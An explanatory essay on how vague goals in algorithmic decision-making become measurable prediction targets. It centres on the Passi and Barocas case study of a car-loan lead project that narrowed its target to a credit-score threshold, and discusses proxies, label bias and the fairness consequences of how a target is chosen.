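# Problem formulation in algorithmic systems: how vague goals become measurable targets, and whether the targets measure what was meant

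## What has to be decided before a predictive model can be trained?

Problem formulation means turning a practical goal into a task that data and a model can address. A company may want good sales staff, or a hospital may want to find its neediest patients. Before a model can help, somebody has to decide what it should predict, for which people, and from which records. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) cites David Hand, who in 1994 called this step "one of the most difficult parts of statistical analysis". It matters to many more people now that employers, lenders, courts and welfare agencies act on predictions about individuals, because the choice of what to predict can determine who gets a job or a loan.

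### Learning from past cases

Most of these predictions come from supervised learning, a family of methods that fit a formula to past cases and then apply it to new ones. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, explain it with a spreadsheet. Each row is a worker whom a firm hired in the past. Most of the columns hold features, which are facts from the worker's application, such as education and earlier jobs. One more column holds the target variable, which is the outcome the model has to predict, such as how much the worker sold in the first year. The value in that column for each worker is that worker's label.

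Write $x_i$ for the features of worker $i$, $y_i$ for the label, and $f$ for the formula. Training means searching for the $f$ that makes the average squared error over the $n$ past workers,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i - f(x_i)\bigr)^2,$$

as small as possible. (Other measures of error are common too, and nothing below depends on which one the builder picks.) The resulting formula takes in the application of somebody the firm has never employed and gives back a number, roughly the average outcome of past workers who resembled that applicant. The builder then tries the formula on held-out data, meaning rows that played no part in the training. A formula can fit the quirks of the rows it came from and be useless elsewhere, and held-out rows expose that.

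Outsiders tend to worry about the middle of this process, where the computer works out which features matter. Kleinberg and colleagues think the worry is in the wrong place. If left-handed and right-handed police officers have performed equally well, the training procedure will find no use for handedness, whatever the programmer thinks about it. People choose the rows, the columns and the target, and after that the formula follows more or less mechanically. (This assumes a builder who sticks to the standard procedure. A dishonest one could still tamper with the formula by hand.)

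### The "good" salesperson

Passi and Barocas illustrate the choice of target with a hiring problem. An employer wants good salespeople, and by "good" it partly means personable. Its records don't capture that trait, which is hard to define and measure. Sales figures are easier to monitor, so the employer uses those instead, and the problem of finding good salespeople becomes one of predicting how much each applicant would sell.

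Social scientists call the quality the employer had in mind a construct, an idea that nobody can observe directly. Its operationalisation is the particular way of turning it into something recorded, such as dollars of sales booked in the first twelve months. The sales figure is a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for one that nobody recorded. Features can also be proxies, as when a degree stands in for diligence. A target is not always a proxy, since an employer who cares only about revenue can make revenue itself the target.

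The vocabulary entered this debate largely through *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021). One of its examples is socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others. The simplest way to operationalise it is to use income as a proxy and treat the two as equal, which ranks a wealthy artist with a low income far too low. Jacobs and Wallach warn that people who build computational systems tend to conflate a construct with its operationalisation, and then cannot notice a mismatch between them. A firm makes this mistake when it labels its column of predicted sales "candidate quality".

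Instead of sales, the same employer could predict how well an applicant will work with others, or whether customers will enjoy dealing with them, as Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*. Real employers have also predicted length of stay. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), given to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, describes Evolv, a company that built a tool for clients with rapid staff turnover to estimate how likely workers were to leave.

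Suppose a firm has kept first-year sales, length of stay and managers' ratings for all its past salespeople. It trains three models on the same rows and features, one for each target, and scores four applicants with each model. The numbers are invented.

| Applicant | Predicted first-year sales | Predicted length of stay | Predicted manager rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $310,000 | 11 months | 3.1 |
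| Ben | $220,000 | 38 months | 3.4 |
| Carla | $240,000 | 20 months | 4.6 |
| David | $280,000 | 31 months | 4.2 |

With one vacancy, the firm hires Ana if "good" means sales, Ben if it means staying, and Carla if it means pleasing the manager. Nothing about the applicants or the data has changed between the three answers, and all three models could be equally accurate. (Real outcomes would probably overlap more than these do, since people who sell well may also stay longer.)

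David comes second on every target and so never gets the job, which looks odd. One solution is to combine the targets. If each column is rescaled so that the lowest of the four applicants scores 0 and the highest 1, David has the highest plain average, 0.71, ahead of Carla on 0.52. Watson-Daniels and colleagues call a weighted sum of this kind an "index model", and public agencies use such sums. The Allegheny Housing Assessment, which helps decide which homeless people get housing services first, adds up predictions of three events in the following year (inpatient mental health care, a jail booking, and four or more emergency-room visits). But someone also has to choose the weights. If sales gets 70 per cent of the weight and the other two targets get 15 per cent each, Ana leads again, by 0.70 to David's 0.69.

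Using a partly synthetic copy of real hospital records, Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that varying the mix of targets could change which patients a programme selects considerably more than swapping between nearly equally accurate models of a single target. This is only one dataset, but it suggests that a team can spend its effort comparing models when its earlier choice of targets has a larger effect on who is selected.

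A human hiring manager also has to decide what "good" means, but usually does so without telling anyone. Kleinberg and colleagues see an advantage for algorithms here, because somebody has to write the target down. If the firm keeps the records, a court or a critic can then ask whether the target was reasonable.

### The remaining choices

Even a target with an obvious name needs a precise definition. A lender who wants to predict default must decide how many months of missed payments count as one. A tax authority choosing whom to audit can predict the amount of misreported tax, or only whether it exceeds some threshold. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) reports that this seemingly technical difference greatly changes whom the model selects. Similarly, if the sales firm's target is whether someone met a modest yearly quota, a star seller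 and a merely solid one get the same label.

Then come the features, and with them the question of what the firm may use and what it bothers to collect. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine an employer who compiles rankings of four-year colleges and leaves out two-year colleges, which Black students attend at relatively higher rates; the model can then tell the graduates of the first kind apart and not the second. Evolv ran into a different difficulty. The distance between home and workplace turned out to be one of the best predictors of who would leave, but where people live in the United States tracks race, and the company dropped the feature for that reason. (Lawyers often use "proxy" for exactly this, a neutral-looking feature that tracks membership of a protected group. The sense above, a stand-in for an unrecorded quantity, is the one that matters for targets.)

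Somebody also has to decide which population the model will make predictions about. A school district that wants to predict who will fail to graduate can make its predictions about pupils in seventh, ninth or eleventh grade, and these are different tasks with different uses. It also matters how people entered the population. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, note that a model which predicts the behaviour of arrested people applies only to those whom police chose to arrest, so a fairness check limited to that group can miss unfairness in how people came to be arrested. A hiring model has a related gap, because the firm has sales figures only for the people it hired.

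The last decision is what to do with the prediction. The diagram of problem formulation in *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) includes this step alongside the target and the features, and that seems right. The sales firm could offer the job to the top scorer, interview the top ten, or show the scores to a manager who is free to ignore them. The set of possible actions matters as much as the rule for choosing among them. Mitchell and colleagues observe that the usual options in bail decisions are to release, set bail or detain, which leaves out text-message reminders of court dates or money for transport. When reminders are an option, a high predicted risk of missing court looks like a reason to send one rather than a reason for jail. Likewise, a firm whose model predicts short stays for women can turn them away or ask why women leave. The model cannot help explain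 why, because it predicts how people fare in the workplace as it has been, and its output will make the effects of a hostile workplace look like facts about the applicants.

People with technical training find these decisions harder than they sound. Black and colleagues gave 37 graduate students, all of whom had already taken a machine learning class, a lecture of about 45 minutes on how models are built and where harm can enter. The students then had half an hour to work in teams and describe a predictive task in a field of their choice. The finance team proposed to assess "creditworthiness", which is a construct, not a target. In the organ transplant team, some members described the task as deciding who should receive an organ, and others as predicting who would receive one at a given hospital. Labels exist for who received an organ, and a model trained on them will reproduce the hospital's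 past decisions. No dataset records who should have received one. A half-hour exercise in one class is weak evidence about professionals, though the researchers say it matches their experience of working with public policy practitioners.

### Why a good test score does not settle the matter

Testing may not catch a badly chosen target. A model trained to predict sales is tested by comparing its predictions with the actual sales of held-out workers, so it can do well even if sales are a poor guide to who is a good salesperson.

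A model can predict its label accurately even if the label doesn't measure the intended construct. The test error compares each prediction $f(x_i)$ with the label $y_i$ on rows not used in training, and the construct isn't part of the formula. If a firm's accounts were correct to the cent and a model forecast them very accurately, the firm could predict sales. It still wouldn't know whether high sales mean a good salesperson or only a rich territory, because that depends on how $y$ relates to the salesperson's ability, which nobody recorded.

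Wrong labels are hard to detect by testing a model on held-out rows, because those rows normally come from the same process as the training rows and carry the same mistakes. In the case of the manager ratings, suppose older and younger salespeople do equally good work, worth a 4, but managers give the younger ones a 4 and the older ones 3.5. One model predicts 4 for everybody, which is correct about the work. Another predicts 4 for the young and 3.5 for the old. On a test set of a hundred workers, half of them older, the second model has zero error, while the first is off by half a point on fifty people. Anyone who chooses between them on test accuracy will pick the model that reproduces the managers' prejudice. Passi and Barocas write that when training and test data share the same mislabelling, there is "simply no way to know when the model is making mistakes". That is true if the labels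 are the only evidence, but somebody with outside evidence, such as a blind review of the same salespeople's work, could still find the mistakes.

The same gap exists wherever an institution's own actions produce the data. As Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, a model that appears to predict re-arrests accurately may predict crime poorly, because police do not arrest everyone who offends, and they arrest some groups at higher rates than others for similar conduct.

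Held-out accuracy is still useful as evidence that the features carry information about the target and that the pattern extends beyond the training rows. A model that fails on held-out data is useless. But comparing accuracy across targets doesn't show which target is better. If length of stay proves easier to predict than sales, the firm has learned something about its data, but not which of the two better captures a good salesperson. To learn that, it needs the kind of evidence social scientists gather about reliability (whether the measure would give the same result twice) and validity (whether it captures the intended thing).

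This literature covers several separate questions. Passi and Barocas studied how people choose a target by following a company's attempt to predict the quality of its car-loan leads. Jacobs and Wallach asked whether the chosen quantity measures what its users meant by it, and Coston and colleagues asked whether using a predictive model for the decision is justified at all.

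## What happened when a company tried to predict the quality of its car-loan leads?

Passi and Barocas followed one project at a large American company from early discussions about its goal until it stopped. Guerdan and colleagues consider this study the most detailed account so far of how problem formulation happens in practice. The company changed what it was trying to predict several times but never got a model it could use. Passi and Barocas describe what forced each change.

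### Six months on the data science team

The paper calls the company DataVector and gives everyone in it a false name. DataVector is a multi-billion-dollar e-commerce and media business, founded in the 1990s, that owns smaller firms in fields such as health and cars. Samir Passi applied for a job there as a data scientist, got it after the usual technical interviews, and worked on the central data science team between June and November 2017. The team had eight to eleven members, counting him. He held more than 50 interviews, wrote more than 400 pages of field notes and took more than 100 photographs. (Guerdan and colleagues describe an eighteen-month study, but the original paper gives six months.)

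A second paper, *Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018), fills some gaps. It uses different pseudonyms but clearly describes the same project, since it quotes several of the same remarks with the same dates. It also gives the terms of access. Staff could opt out, and the company could decide what Passi was allowed to collect. He could not copy its datasets or code, and the analysis was for the researchers alone.

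Having a real job at the company helped Passi, since within about four weeks the data scientists were discussing their technical problems with him as a colleague. But business staff also saw him as one of the data scientists and softened their criticism, suggesting for instance that the problem might be on the business side. Passi had to remind them that this was a research interview and that he would not pass on their complaints. Their explanations of what went wrong may therefore understate their criticism of the data scientists.

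### From quality to financeability

The project belonged to CarCorp, a DataVector subsidiary. CarCorp deals in "special financing", meaning car loans for people with low credit scores (usually between 300 and 600) or little credit history. These people fill in an online form, and CarCorp sells each person's details to car dealers as a lead. A lead includes the person's name, address, mortgage and employment, and sometimes the make of car they want. Few dealers collect leads themselves, because it takes money and technical skill.

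Brian, a project manager at CarCorp, wanted to use data science to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would go on paying for them. Nobody had a settled definition of quality. Some of his colleagues thought it depended on the person's salary. For others a lead was good if the dealer had the right car in stock. They could all agree that a good lead brought the dealer business, and from there the business team narrowed the question to whether the person was likely to buy a car, or be able to finance one, at that dealer. In the working definition only the second half survived, and quality became "financeability". (The two can come apart, since someone whose loan is approved may still not buy the car.)

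Dealers had different approval processes, so a person one dealer would finance could be hopeless for another. The teams therefore made the definition specific to the dealer, which turned the problem into a matching task. For each lead $i$ and each dealer $d$, a model would estimate

$$p_{id} = \text{the probability that dealer } d \text{ finances lead } i,$$

and CarCorp would send the lead to the dealer with the highest value.

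The labels for such a model would be the dealers' past decisions. CarCorp had close to two million leads in 2017 alone, but few decisions, because most dealers didn't report whom they had approved and CarCorp had not found an effective incentive for them to do so. The data scientists concluded that matching was impossible with the data they had. They told the business team to invest in collecting dealers' decisions, and both teams began looking for something already in the database that could serve as labels instead.

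The abandoned target was in principle the project's best, because it came closest to what the dealers were paying for. It failed for lack of labels, before the difficulty of the prediction itself became an issue.

### From dealers' decisions to credit scores

Ron, a business analyst at CarCorp, illustrated the problem with two imaginary applicants. They have the same age, income and housing payment, but their credit scores are so different that a dealer can finance only one of them. CarCorp cannot tell the two apart, and if it happens to send a dealer a run of applicants the dealer can't finance, the dealer may not renew.

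Unlike dealers, who run a credit check with the applicant's consent when arranging a loan, CarCorp could not see exact credit scores. *Permissible purposes of consumer reports*, a section of the U.S. Code, lists when a credit bureau may release a report, including on the person's written instructions or for a credit transaction involving that person. CarCorp makes no lending decisions, and the people filling in its form had no particular reason to give it permission.

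What it did have was approximate score ranges, such as 476 to 525, for about 10 per cent of its leads, or about 100,000. Some came from business affiliates that had asked applicants to state their own scores. Others came with leads bought from third-party lending agencies, which had consent to look at the official reports. (Passi and Jackson put the total at about a million leads. Neither paper explains how that figure relates to the two million for 2017.)

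CarCorp first used the ranges as a feature, and could predict financeability better when it added them to the other facts about a lead. The business team then asked whether machine learning could fill in the missing ranges for the other 90 per cent, although its own analysts had found them hard to predict with traditional statistics. The credit score, previously a feature, now became the target variable. Guerdan and colleagues call this kind of replacement "swapping". Passi and Barocas describe the result as a chain of proxies, in which the score stood in for the dealer's decision, which stood in for financeability, which stood in for quality.

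The new target gave a model far more to learn from, with score ranges for 100,000 leads instead of a handful of dealers' decisions. But it couldn't solve the problem of Ron's two applicants. Their recorded features were identical, so any model would predict the same score for both. Telling them apart would require a fact about them that CarCorp had not recorded.

People on the project also disagreed about which records to trust. At the end of May 2017, Alex, the project's data scientist, noticed that more than 50,000 applicants earned over $5,000 a month. He couldn't see why they would need special financing, so he suspected errors in the data and wanted to fix them before going further. The director of data science told him to leave the data alone, because someone with a good salary can still have a bad credit record. DataVector's chief technology officer agreed, adding that such applicants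 might have built up debts or filed for bankruptcy. If Alex had removed those records, the model's training data would have lacked some of CarCorp's ordinary customers.

### The threshold of 500

The ranges came from several suppliers, which set their boundaries in different places. A person with a score of 490 could appear under 476–525 in one supplier's data and under 451–500 in another's. A model that sorts people into classes needs classes that don't overlap, so Alex began reconciling the ranges.

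The business analysts then offered a shortcut. According to existing market analysis, and to some extent word of mouth, a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of approval. If 500 was the number that counted, Alex didn't need to reconcile most of the ranges at all. He could sort them into two classes:

| Range given by a supplier | Class |
|---|---|
| 376–425 | below 500 |
| 401–450 | below 500 |
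| 451–500 | below 500 |
| 476–525 | could be either |
| 501–550 | above 500 |
| 526–575 | above 500 |

The matching problem had become a classification task, in which the model predicted whether a lead's score was above 500. The teams had earlier defined financeability separately for each dealer, because dealers differ, but the new target was the same for every dealer.

Alex understood the rule about 500 as close to absolute. He said in June that below 500 "the dealer will simply kill the deal", which is stronger than the analysts' claim about improved chances. Published figures support the weaker version. *Subprime Auto Loan*, from the credit bureau Experian, labels scores from 501 to 600 "subprime" and scores from 300 to 500 "deep subprime", but it also lists average loan terms for the lower group, so some lenders do lend to them. *Originations Archives*, from the trade publication Auto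 Remarketing, gives Experian's figure for the last quarter of 2017, when deep subprime borrowers accounted for 3.77 per cent of all car-finance contracts. That figure excludes people who were turned down, so approval could still fall steeply below 500.

The US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, draws the line elsewhere. *Examining potential impact of high vehicle costs on Americans* counts scores below 540 as deep subprime and notes that definitions vary between sources. CarCorp's number was a reasonable rule of thumb, but the project made it the definition of a good lead. Neither paper reports that anyone checked it against the dealers' decisions that CarCorp did have.

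Even with the shortcut, Alex had no usable label for the great many leads in the range from 476 to 525, which spans the threshold, because the supplier's record didn't show which class was correct. These leads also mattered most, since the purpose was to find applicants just good enough to get a loan. Alex tried various ways of dividing them, but by his account none worked, and accuracy was at best slightly better than a coin flip.

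Passi and Jackson report one more attempt, which Passi and Barocas leave out. Alex deleted every lead in the 476–525 range and reached 76 per cent accuracy. He admitted that the solution was imperfect but thought it was a good way forward.

The 76 per cent figure is less encouraging than it looks. Passi and Jackson define it as the share of leads marked "above 500" that really were above 500. They compare it with an even chance, but the right comparison depends on what proportion of the remaining leads had scores above 500, which they don't give. If three quarters did, a rule that marked everybody "above 500" would score 75 per cent. CarCorp also couldn't have repeated the deletion in use, because the leads it wanted to classify had no score range attached. The model would have had to classify people near 500, on whom it had never been tested.

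### The search for more data

Alex blamed the poor results partly on the range around 500 and partly on the features. CarCorp's form didn't collect enough information to tell one kind of applicant from another. The team had already begun looking for outside data, a job that Cliff, the director of data science, had given to Marcus, the project manager. They planned to see how much free data helped before paying for any.

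Marcus found little data that was both free and reliable. The tax authority published figures by zip code on subjects such as income, tax returns and housing affordability. Alex tried each dataset, and none improved the model. That is perhaps unsurprising, because a zip-code average is the same for every applicant in the zip code and can't distinguish between two neighbours with different credit histories.

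That left commercial data from companies such as Experian. On 16 June Marcus offered to get it if Alex thought it would help, and Alex answered that they would have to buy it first for him to know. The cost was hard to justify without evidence that the data would help, and the evidence was only available to a buyer. Cliff told them to read the description on Experian's website and work it out between them. Alex read it, wasn't convinced, and the team didn't buy. (Some vendors will let a customer test a small extract, which would have been a way out. Neither paper mentions one.)

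Two months later the project stopped for lack of usable progress. Nobody could think of another way to formulate the problem with the data they had.

### What the staff blamed

Alex thought the data was at fault. Ron, interviewed in November, said that the business team had perhaps expected "magic" from data science, but he mainly blamed the nature of the problem. He argued that people with good credit resemble each other because they pay on time and have a steady income. People with bad credit got there in many ways, such as gambling, divorce, or a past period of unstable work, and most of this never appears in a database. He believed that a model could distinguish a score of 750 from one of 450, but CarCorp needed to distinguish between different kinds of low score.

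Ron called this a selection-bias problem, but CarCorp's applicants, though unlike the general population, were exactly the people it wanted to sort, so the sample was not biased for that purpose. The problem he describes is closer to what statisticians call restriction of range. If a model's guesses are typically off by 60 points, it will almost always rank a 750 above a 450, but it will often rank a 480 above a 520. A model that looks good on the whole population can therefore be close to useless within a narrow band.

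If Alex was right, better data might have saved the project. If Ron was right, buying data would have wasted money, because the causes of bad credit are too varied for any dataset on the market to capture. CarCorp never bought the data, so we can't tell who was right. Ron may also have made his remark about "magic" partly out of politeness, since he was talking to a member of the data science team.

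Ron explained the project's failure by saying that it was hard to tell which scores were above 500. He didn't say that lead quality had proved hard to define, or that dealers were still receiving poor leads. As Passi and Barocas point out, this was a different failure from the one people might have expected. The business team had adopted the threshold for convenience some months before, and Ron was now judging the whole project by it.

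Brian had a different complaint, about a presentation his team had received with some accuracy figures and the name of a technique. He told Passi that they hadn't liked the numbers and that nobody had explained, in a way they could follow, how the model reached its results. Alex had used a neural network, whose individual predictions are hard even for specialists to explain, and he didn't think the explanation was important. Cliff wanted to run a pilot to see whether dealers' opinion of the leads improved, but the business team didn't trust the model enough even for that.

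Because of this refusal, the project lost its best test. Of all the checks described in either paper, only the pilot would have compared the final target with the original goal. Alex had measured only how accurately his models predicted a score class.

### How far one case goes

A single case can be strong evidence against a general claim. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, uses Karl Popper's example that one black swan is enough to refute the statement that all swans are white. The CarCorp case similarly refutes the idea that a company always decides what it wants before it looks for data to predict it, because the missing data, the overlapping ranges and a rule of thumb all changed what the company was looking for.

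We can't tell from this case how often this happens. Flyvbjerg recommends studying unusual cases because they tend to be richer in information than typical ones, but a case chosen for that reason can't be treated as average. Passi and Barocas say they picked this project because the work of problem formulation was especially visible in it. They also report similar dynamics in several other projects at DataVector, but they don't describe those projects, all of which took place at the same company over the same six months.

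CarCorp is unlikely to be an isolated case, though the other studies available don't show how common such cases are. The data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed in education and healthcare also swapped one target for another, and sometimes gave up a project when nothing worked. *Tempo* (2025), which presents a tool for specifying predictive tasks, mentions the car-finance project alongside a two-year field study of how a company looked for "good" candidates to hire.

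The evidence for the technical findings is weaker than the evidence for how the target changed. Outsiders can't rerun the models, because the data is confidential and the company's real name is unknown. The claims that no free dataset helped and that the models were about as accurate as a coin flip both come from Alex, one data scientist using the methods of 2017. Another analyst might have done better with the same records, and the case doesn't show that the problem was insoluble.

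The case also provides no evidence about borrowers. As far as either paper reports, the project stopped before any dealer received a lead that the model had chosen, so we can only reason about how each target would have affected people looking for a loan.

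## In what sense is the translation negotiated, and why does that matter for fairness?

CarCorp set out to predict dealers' decisions and ended up predicting whether a credit score was above 500. Passi and Barocas think the goal itself changes while people try out data, methods and budgets. Since there was no fixed goal to keep to, they don't think the change shows that the team translated its goal badly.

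### The older advice

In *Deconstructing Statistical Questions*, Hand (1994) complained that many statisticians answer a mathematically convenient question instead of the researcher's. Hand called this an error of the third kind, meaning the right answer to the wrong question. In one example, an English and a French researcher compare the fuel efficiency of two types of car, using two cars of each type.

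| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per gallon | 1 and 4 (average 2.5) | 2 and 2 (average 2) |
| Gallons per mile | 1 and 0.25 (average 0.625) | 0.5 and 0.5 (average 0.5) |

The English researcher averages miles per gallon and prefers type 1. The French researcher averages gallons per mile and prefers type 2. They have the same data and neither has made a mistake in arithmetic. Hand's solution is to go back to what the researcher wants to know. Someone with a fixed journey to make cares about gallons per mile, so type 2 is better. (When the paper was discussed at the Royal Statistical Society, M. C. Jones proposed a different kind of average on which the two types tie. Hand replied that this merely answers yet another question.)

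This advice assumes that the researcher has a question, or can get to one with help. Hand recognised that the data limit which questions people can ask, and so wanted them to choose what to collect based on what they want to know. CarCorp, by contrast, already had its records, which it had gathered to sell leads.

Companies ran into similar trouble in the 1990s, when they began searching large databases for useful patterns. Passi and Barocas recount that by 1996 the leading writers on "knowledge discovery in databases", a forerunner of data science, were warning that much of the effort can go into asking the right question. Chapman, Clinton and colleagues (2000) then set out a standard six-phase procedure in *CRISP-DM 1.0*, on behalf of a consortium that included DaimlerChrysler. In the first phase, "business understanding", the analyst finds out what the client really wants and converts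 it into a data problem. For example, the business goal might be to increase catalogue sales to existing customers, and the data goal to predict how many widgets each customer will buy, given past purchases, personal details and the price.

Even in this textbook example, the conversion changes what is being measured. The number of widgets a customer will buy differs from the number of *extra* widgets they will buy because they received a catalogue. A company that sends catalogues to its predicted best buyers may be sending them to people who would have bought anyway.

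Passi and Barocas object that "converting" is the hard part and that the manual leaves it almost unexplained. That seems fair, but the older work is closer to their view than this suggests. Chapman and colleagues say that the order of the phases isn't rigid and that moving back and forth between them is always necessary. Some of the statisticians who discussed Hand's paper went further. Donald Preece pointed out that the client is usually a committee whose members want different things, so the statistician has to be good at compromise. P. Lovie and A. D. Lovie wrote of the "negotiations" between client and statistician, and doubted that anyone could identify the client's aims unambiguously. Hand didn't see this as a serious obstacle, though he agreed that both parties should have to justify their choices. Passi and Barocas add a detailed record of a goal changing inside a company, and an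 argument about what this means for fairness.

### What "negotiated" and "elastic" mean

Passi and Barocas call the translation negotiated to mean that it depends on the judgement of several people and on the available data, methods and money. At CarCorp, a business analyst's rule of thumb and the shortage of dealers' decisions both helped to determine the target.

"Elastic" describes how the goal changed. Everyone at CarCorp could still say the project was about improving lead quality, even after the test of a good lead had moved from a dealer's decision to a credit score. Passi and Barocas think the goal stayed recognisable while its practical meaning changed, not that one objective replaced another. They give no test for when a goal has stretched so far that it has become a different one, which makes the idea hard to refute.

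Their boldest claim is that lead quality was an artefact of how the staff defined and measured it, not "a preexisting variable waiting to be measured". In a later column, Hand considers a contrasting case, whether the passengers on a plane weigh too much. Airlines multiply an average weight by the number of passengers, but they could in principle check that estimate by putting everybody on a giant scale. CarCorp had no such check for lead quality, because its staff disagreed about what "quality" meant and no measurement could have settled that disagreement.

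The claim is weaker for goals that start out fairly precise. CarCorp wanted better leads so that dealers would renew their contracts, and a dealer either renews or doesn't, however anyone defines quality. Renewals couldn't simply replace the target, because the model needed a label for each lead, and renewals apply to dealers. The plane example also counts against the statement in Passi and Barocas's abstract that problem specifications are "always" negotiated and elastic. The argument is strongest for goals stated in words such as "quality", "merit" and "risk", which people can accept without agreeing on what they mean.

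### How much a chain of proxies can lose

CarCorp's chain of proxies goes from quality to financeability, then to dealers' decisions, then to credit scores, and each of the three links sounds reasonable. M. C. Fessey described a similar chain in the discussion of Hand's paper. Economists want to know the value added in an economy but often can't measure it, so they use production, or failing that deliveries, or failing that sales.

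Some invented numbers show what such a chain can cost. Suppose each of CarCorp's three links has a correlation of 0.8, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Suppose also that the relationships are linear and that each quantity depends only on the one before it, so that the credit score is related to quality only through the steps in between. Then the correlations multiply:

$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \approx 0.51.$$

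Squaring this gives 0.26, so the credit score would account for only about a quarter of the variation in quality. And CarCorp would have had only a model's prediction of the score. If that prediction also correlated at 0.8 with the true score, the prediction's correlation with quality would be 0.41, under the same assumptions.

The assumption about dependence matters a lot. For any three quantities $A$, $B$ and $C$, the correlation between the two ends can be as low as

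$$r_{AB}\,r_{BC}-\sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}.$$

With two links of 0.7 this comes to $0.49-0.51=-0.02$. Two fairly strong links therefore don't guarantee even a positive correlation from end to end. Applying the formula twice to three links of 0.8 gives a minimum of about −0.35. (The true figure could also be well above 0.51.)

For example, applicants with higher scores may be more likely to get a dealer's approval, and approved applicants may be more likely to buy a car from that dealer. But the applicants with the highest scores may also get better offers and buy elsewhere. The score would then predict approval well but the dealer's sales poorly. Checking each link separately wouldn't reveal this, so someone would have to compare the scores directly with sales.

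### Which formulation was fairer?

If CarCorp had managed to build both models, the two would have sent different people to the dealers. The table below shows this with invented figures. The matching model estimates each applicant's chance of getting a loan from each of two dealers, based on those dealers' past decisions. It sends the applicant to the dealer more likely to approve the loan, provided the chance is at least 10 per cent. The threshold model sends every applicant with a score above 500 and, for simplicity, makes no errors.

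| Applicant | Score | Chance at dealer A | Chance at dealer B | Matching | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eve | 470 | 35% | 5% | sent to A | not sent |
| Farid | 540 | 6% | 4% | not sent | sent |
| Grace | 560 | 60% | 40% | sent to A | sent |
| Hugo | 450 | 3% | 8% | not sent | not sent |

Dealer A has often lent to people like Eve, who has a low score but a steady job. Both dealers have seldom lent to people from Farid's part of town, whatever their scores.

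Passi and Barocas argue that neither formulation is fairer on every principle. Someone who wants to give each person the best chance of a loan will tend to prefer matching, because it can find the one dealer willing to lend to Eve. Without the 10 per cent minimum, it would send even Hugo to a dealer. Someone who mainly wants to avoid repeating dealers' prejudices may prefer the threshold, because it sends Farid to dealers who have ignored people like him. But the threshold also shuts out everyone below 500, including people whom dealers used to finance, so it could also change dealers' habits for the worse.

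The case for matching has better evidence behind it, because it relies on what dealers have already done, while the case for the threshold relies on a guess that dealers will lend to new kinds of applicants once they see them. If they keep refusing people like Farid, he gains nothing from the threshold and Eve loses a real chance. The threshold also avoids old prejudice only to the extent that credit scores are free of it.

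Neither target measures whether the loan would be good for the borrower. CarCorp's customers were the dealers, and both targets define a good applicant from the dealer's point of view. People who debated only these two targets would overlook the borrower's interests.

### Three ways a target can put a group at a disadvantage

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) examines how hiring models and similar systems can discriminate without anyone intending it. Passi and Barocas draw on that article for three reasons why the choice of target affects how a group fares.

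The quality that a target measures may be unevenly distributed between groups. If women have tended to leave a firm sooner than men, a model that predicts length of stay will favour men even if every record is correct. The employer may have a good reason to care about length of stay, but another target might serve the business just as well with a smaller gap between the groups. An employer can also choose a neutral-sounding target because it excludes people.

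The records may measure the quality less accurately for some groups, as when the managers rated older salespeople half a point too low for equally good work.

The available features may also predict the outcome less well for some people than for others. Suppose that half the applicants in each of two groups are qualified, meaning that they have scores above 500, and that all the labels are right. A model classifies 80 per cent of one group correctly and 60 per cent of the other, with its errors spread evenly between qualified and unqualified applicants. It will reject one in five of the qualified applicants in the first group and two in five in the second.

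Some of these problems are easier to test for than others. Counting the people selected from each group can reveal a gap, but not its cause. If the labels are right, comparing accuracy between groups will show whether one group is harder to predict. But ordinary testing misses inaccurate labels, as with the managers' ratings.

Whether data are biased depends on what a project is trying to find out, and at CarCorp that kept changing. Suppose a dealer refuses an applicant out of prejudice. The record of that refusal is a correct label if CarCorp wants to know what the dealer will do, but a misleading one if it wants to know who could repay a loan. This dependence on the project's aim seems to me the best reason for people who care about fairness to pay attention to problem formulation.

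### Is the goal at fault, or the technique?

Some formulations look unfair from the start. Many American colleges use "financial-aid leveraging", which means predicting how much each applicant would pay and how large a discount would win that applicant over from a competitor. Passi and Barocas quote an example from the journalist Matthew Quirk. A college has $20,000 to give away, enough to cover full tuition for one poor student. It can instead offer $5,000 each to four wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Each of them pays the remaining $15,000 a year, so over four years the college takes in

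$$4 \times \$15{,}000 \times 4 = \$240{,}000.$$

The scheme depends on good predictions. If one of the four would have come at full price, the gain falls to $160,000, because the college has given that student $20,000 unnecessarily and would have received the rest of the fees anyway.

Jack Cook, discussing a similar case, blames the goal. If the college had looked for the most diverse group of students that would reach a certain graduation rate, the results would have been different. Peter Danielson puts more of the blame on data mining, which gives colleges new ways of recruiting and so leads them to ask questions they might not otherwise have asked.

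Both have a point. A college can hardly tailor discounts to thousands of applicants without some way of predicting how they will respond. But it could use the same predictions to find poor students who will enrol only if they get a grant, so using the technique doesn't commit it to one policy. Before a computer could work towards Cook's alternative, someone would also have to decide which differences count as diversity, what graduation rate is acceptable, and how much the college is willing to spend.

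Passi and Barocas accept that the two positions are compatible, but think that combining them still leaves out the work in between, where a college decides what it means by a good student and how to trade quality against cost and diversity. The CarCorp case supports this. A series of practical decisions excluded everyone below 500, although the company's original goal was not obviously objectionable and no technique required that cutoff.

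### Did anyone actually negotiate?

There was little negotiation at CarCorp in the usual sense of people who know their interests bargaining over them. Passi and Barocas report that the team never explicitly debated the ethics of its system. Nobody appears to have argued for or against shutting out applicants below 500, and the applicants had no part in the discussions.

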